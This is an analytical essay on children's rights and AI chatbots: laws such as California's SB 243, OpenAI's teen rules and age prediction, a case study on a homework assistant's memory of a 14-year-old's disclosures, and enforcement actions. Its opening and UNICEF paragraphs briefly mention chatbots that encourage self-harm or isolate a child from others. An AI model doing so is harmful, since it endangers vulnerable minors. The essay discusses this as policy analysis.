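Laws on chatbots mostly impose specific duties. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break, and the operator must take reasonable steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit images for them. Like New York's notices, these reminders are easy to check, but a chatbot could send them all on time and still encourage a 14-year-old to confide in nobody else.

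UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, updated in December 2025, comes closer to the convention. In it, UNICEF asks governments and companies to support children's best interests, development and wellbeing, as well as their safety and privacy, but the guidance has no legal force. The campaign group 5Rights still sees serious gaps, and its *Five years of General comment No. 25* cites chatbots that encourage self-harm and educational software that predicts children's results in discriminatory ways.

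In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its published rules for model behaviour. Under these principles, ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety first, even where this conflicts with other goals such as intellectual freedom, and should encourage them to seek support from people they know. This differs slightly from the convention, which doesn't rank protection above access to information. A 15-year-old researching suicide for a school essay has a claim to a real answer, given with care.

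Since January 2026, OpenAI has also used age prediction, which uses a person's account and behaviour to estimate whether they are under 18. Suppose a service has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and its model identifies 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The service then restricts 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and misses 10,000 minors. The company can miss fewer minors by flagging people on weaker evidence, but more adults will then have to prove their age or use the version for teenagers. Age prediction spares most people from showing an identity document, but it requires the company to analyse everyone's behaviour.

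### Should a homework assistant remember what a 14-year-old confides?

Suppose a school gives its students an AI homework assistant. One night a 14-year-old stuck on an algebra problem tells it she can't concentrate because her parents fight every evening and she feels worthless. Should the assistant remember this?

Under the committee's procedure, the company must first establish the facts. In this example, the assistant can store notes about each student indefinitely, the school can ask to see them, and nobody trained in counselling reads them. The company then identifies what is at stake for the student and gives each element a weight.

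Her privacy is at stake because she gave the information while doing homework. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child counts emotions as personal data and wants services to use data only for the purpose for which they collected it. It also objects to educational software that records a child's activity and shares it with her parents without her knowledge.

Protecting her could be a reason to let the assistant remember past conversations. One bad evening may mean little, but an assistant that remembered ten of them could notice that she was getting worse. Whether this would protect her depends on who acts on it, since her parents are part of the problem and the assistant is not a counsellor.

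Memory could support her development by helping the assistant adapt, for example by setting shorter exercises in a difficult month. But it could also lead the assistant to keep treating her as fragile in June because of something she said in November. The committee prefers decisions that people can revise as a child changes, and it doesn't want digital devices to replace contact with other people.

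Freedom of expression matters too. If she learns that the assistant keeps everything, she may stop confiding in it, and perhaps stop looking for help online. An assistant that forgets everything lets her speak freely, but she has to explain herself again each time.

| Option | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remember everything | Could notice that she is getting worse | Keeps intimate details that the school could later read |
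| Forget everything | Protects her privacy best | Misses patterns and can't adapt |
| Tell her parents | An adult learns of the problem | Could make things worse at home and silence her |
| Remember only what she chooses | Gives her control and lets the assistant adapt | Misses patterns she doesn't want noticed |

On these facts, the last option has the strongest case. The assistant should respond kindly, suggest a school counsellor or a helpline, and by default store nothing about her feelings. It can offer to remember something practical, such as "shorter exercises until the end of term", without recording the reason. She should be able to see and delete the note, and it should expire.

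Immediate danger needs a separate rule. If she says she plans to hurt herself, the assistant should give her crisis contacts and alert a trained person at the school. She should know in advance that it will do this. The committee accepts interference with a child's privacy if the law provides for it and it is proportionate to a legitimate purpose. A rule limited to serious danger can meet that test more easily than a permanent record of every sad remark.

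The company would still have to ask students what they think before adopting this policy, without using their real disclosures. It would also have to write down its reasons and review them. If a test showed that students felt 0.02 standard deviations better with full memory, that would count in favour of memory, but the company would have to check whether the narrower kind produced the same gain.

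This answer is weakest for a child who has no safe adult, will not call a helpline and declines to have anything remembered. Full memory might have helped her. A confidential service staffed by trained counsellors could reasonably keep notes, because someone qualified would read them. The answer could also differ for an eight-year-old, who is less able to judge what she is agreeing to.

### Who decides whether a company has complied?

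In the homework case, the company gathered the facts, decided how to weigh them and approved its own conclusion. A company that earns more when students talk longer might always conclude that memory is in the students' interests. To address this, the committee says governments should require businesses to carry out and publish child rights impact assessments, and should give children a way to complain. In a joint letter, 5Rights (2026) also calls for mandatory assessments and effective enforcement. Publication would let outsiders challenge the reasoning, but they could still see only the evidence that the company included. For example, the public learned of Meta's study of body-focused posts from Reuters.

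The threat of penalties creates the opposite bias, because a company that can't tell what counts as harm may remove anything upsetting. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California’s Kids Code Once Again* reads the clauses on wellbeing and best interests as a disguised order not to show children content that might make them sad. This is wrong as a reading of the convention, because General comment No. 25 protects children's access to information and allows filters only against harmful material. A teenager whose mother is dying may need sad content, but a company that fears a fine has little reason to defend her access to it. The objection therefore has force against a vague law, even if the standard behind the law is sound.

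Regulators and courts have acted against particular designs on other legal grounds. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations break the Digital Services Act. Biometric Update's *Paxton, NetChoice both declare victory in court decisions on Texas SCOPE Act* reports that Discord agreed to a temporary court order in Texas that gives it 90 days to introduce the age checks and default protections it already uses in Britain. A federal appeals court kept a central requirement of the SCOPE Act blocked.

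In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their products had addicted her as a child. A negligence case avoids one difficulty that troubled the Ninth Circuit, because the jury hears detailed evidence about one person, much as a family court does. But the case comes after the harm, and the jury decides whether the company took reasonable care. A company could meet that standard without considering what would be best for the children who use its product.
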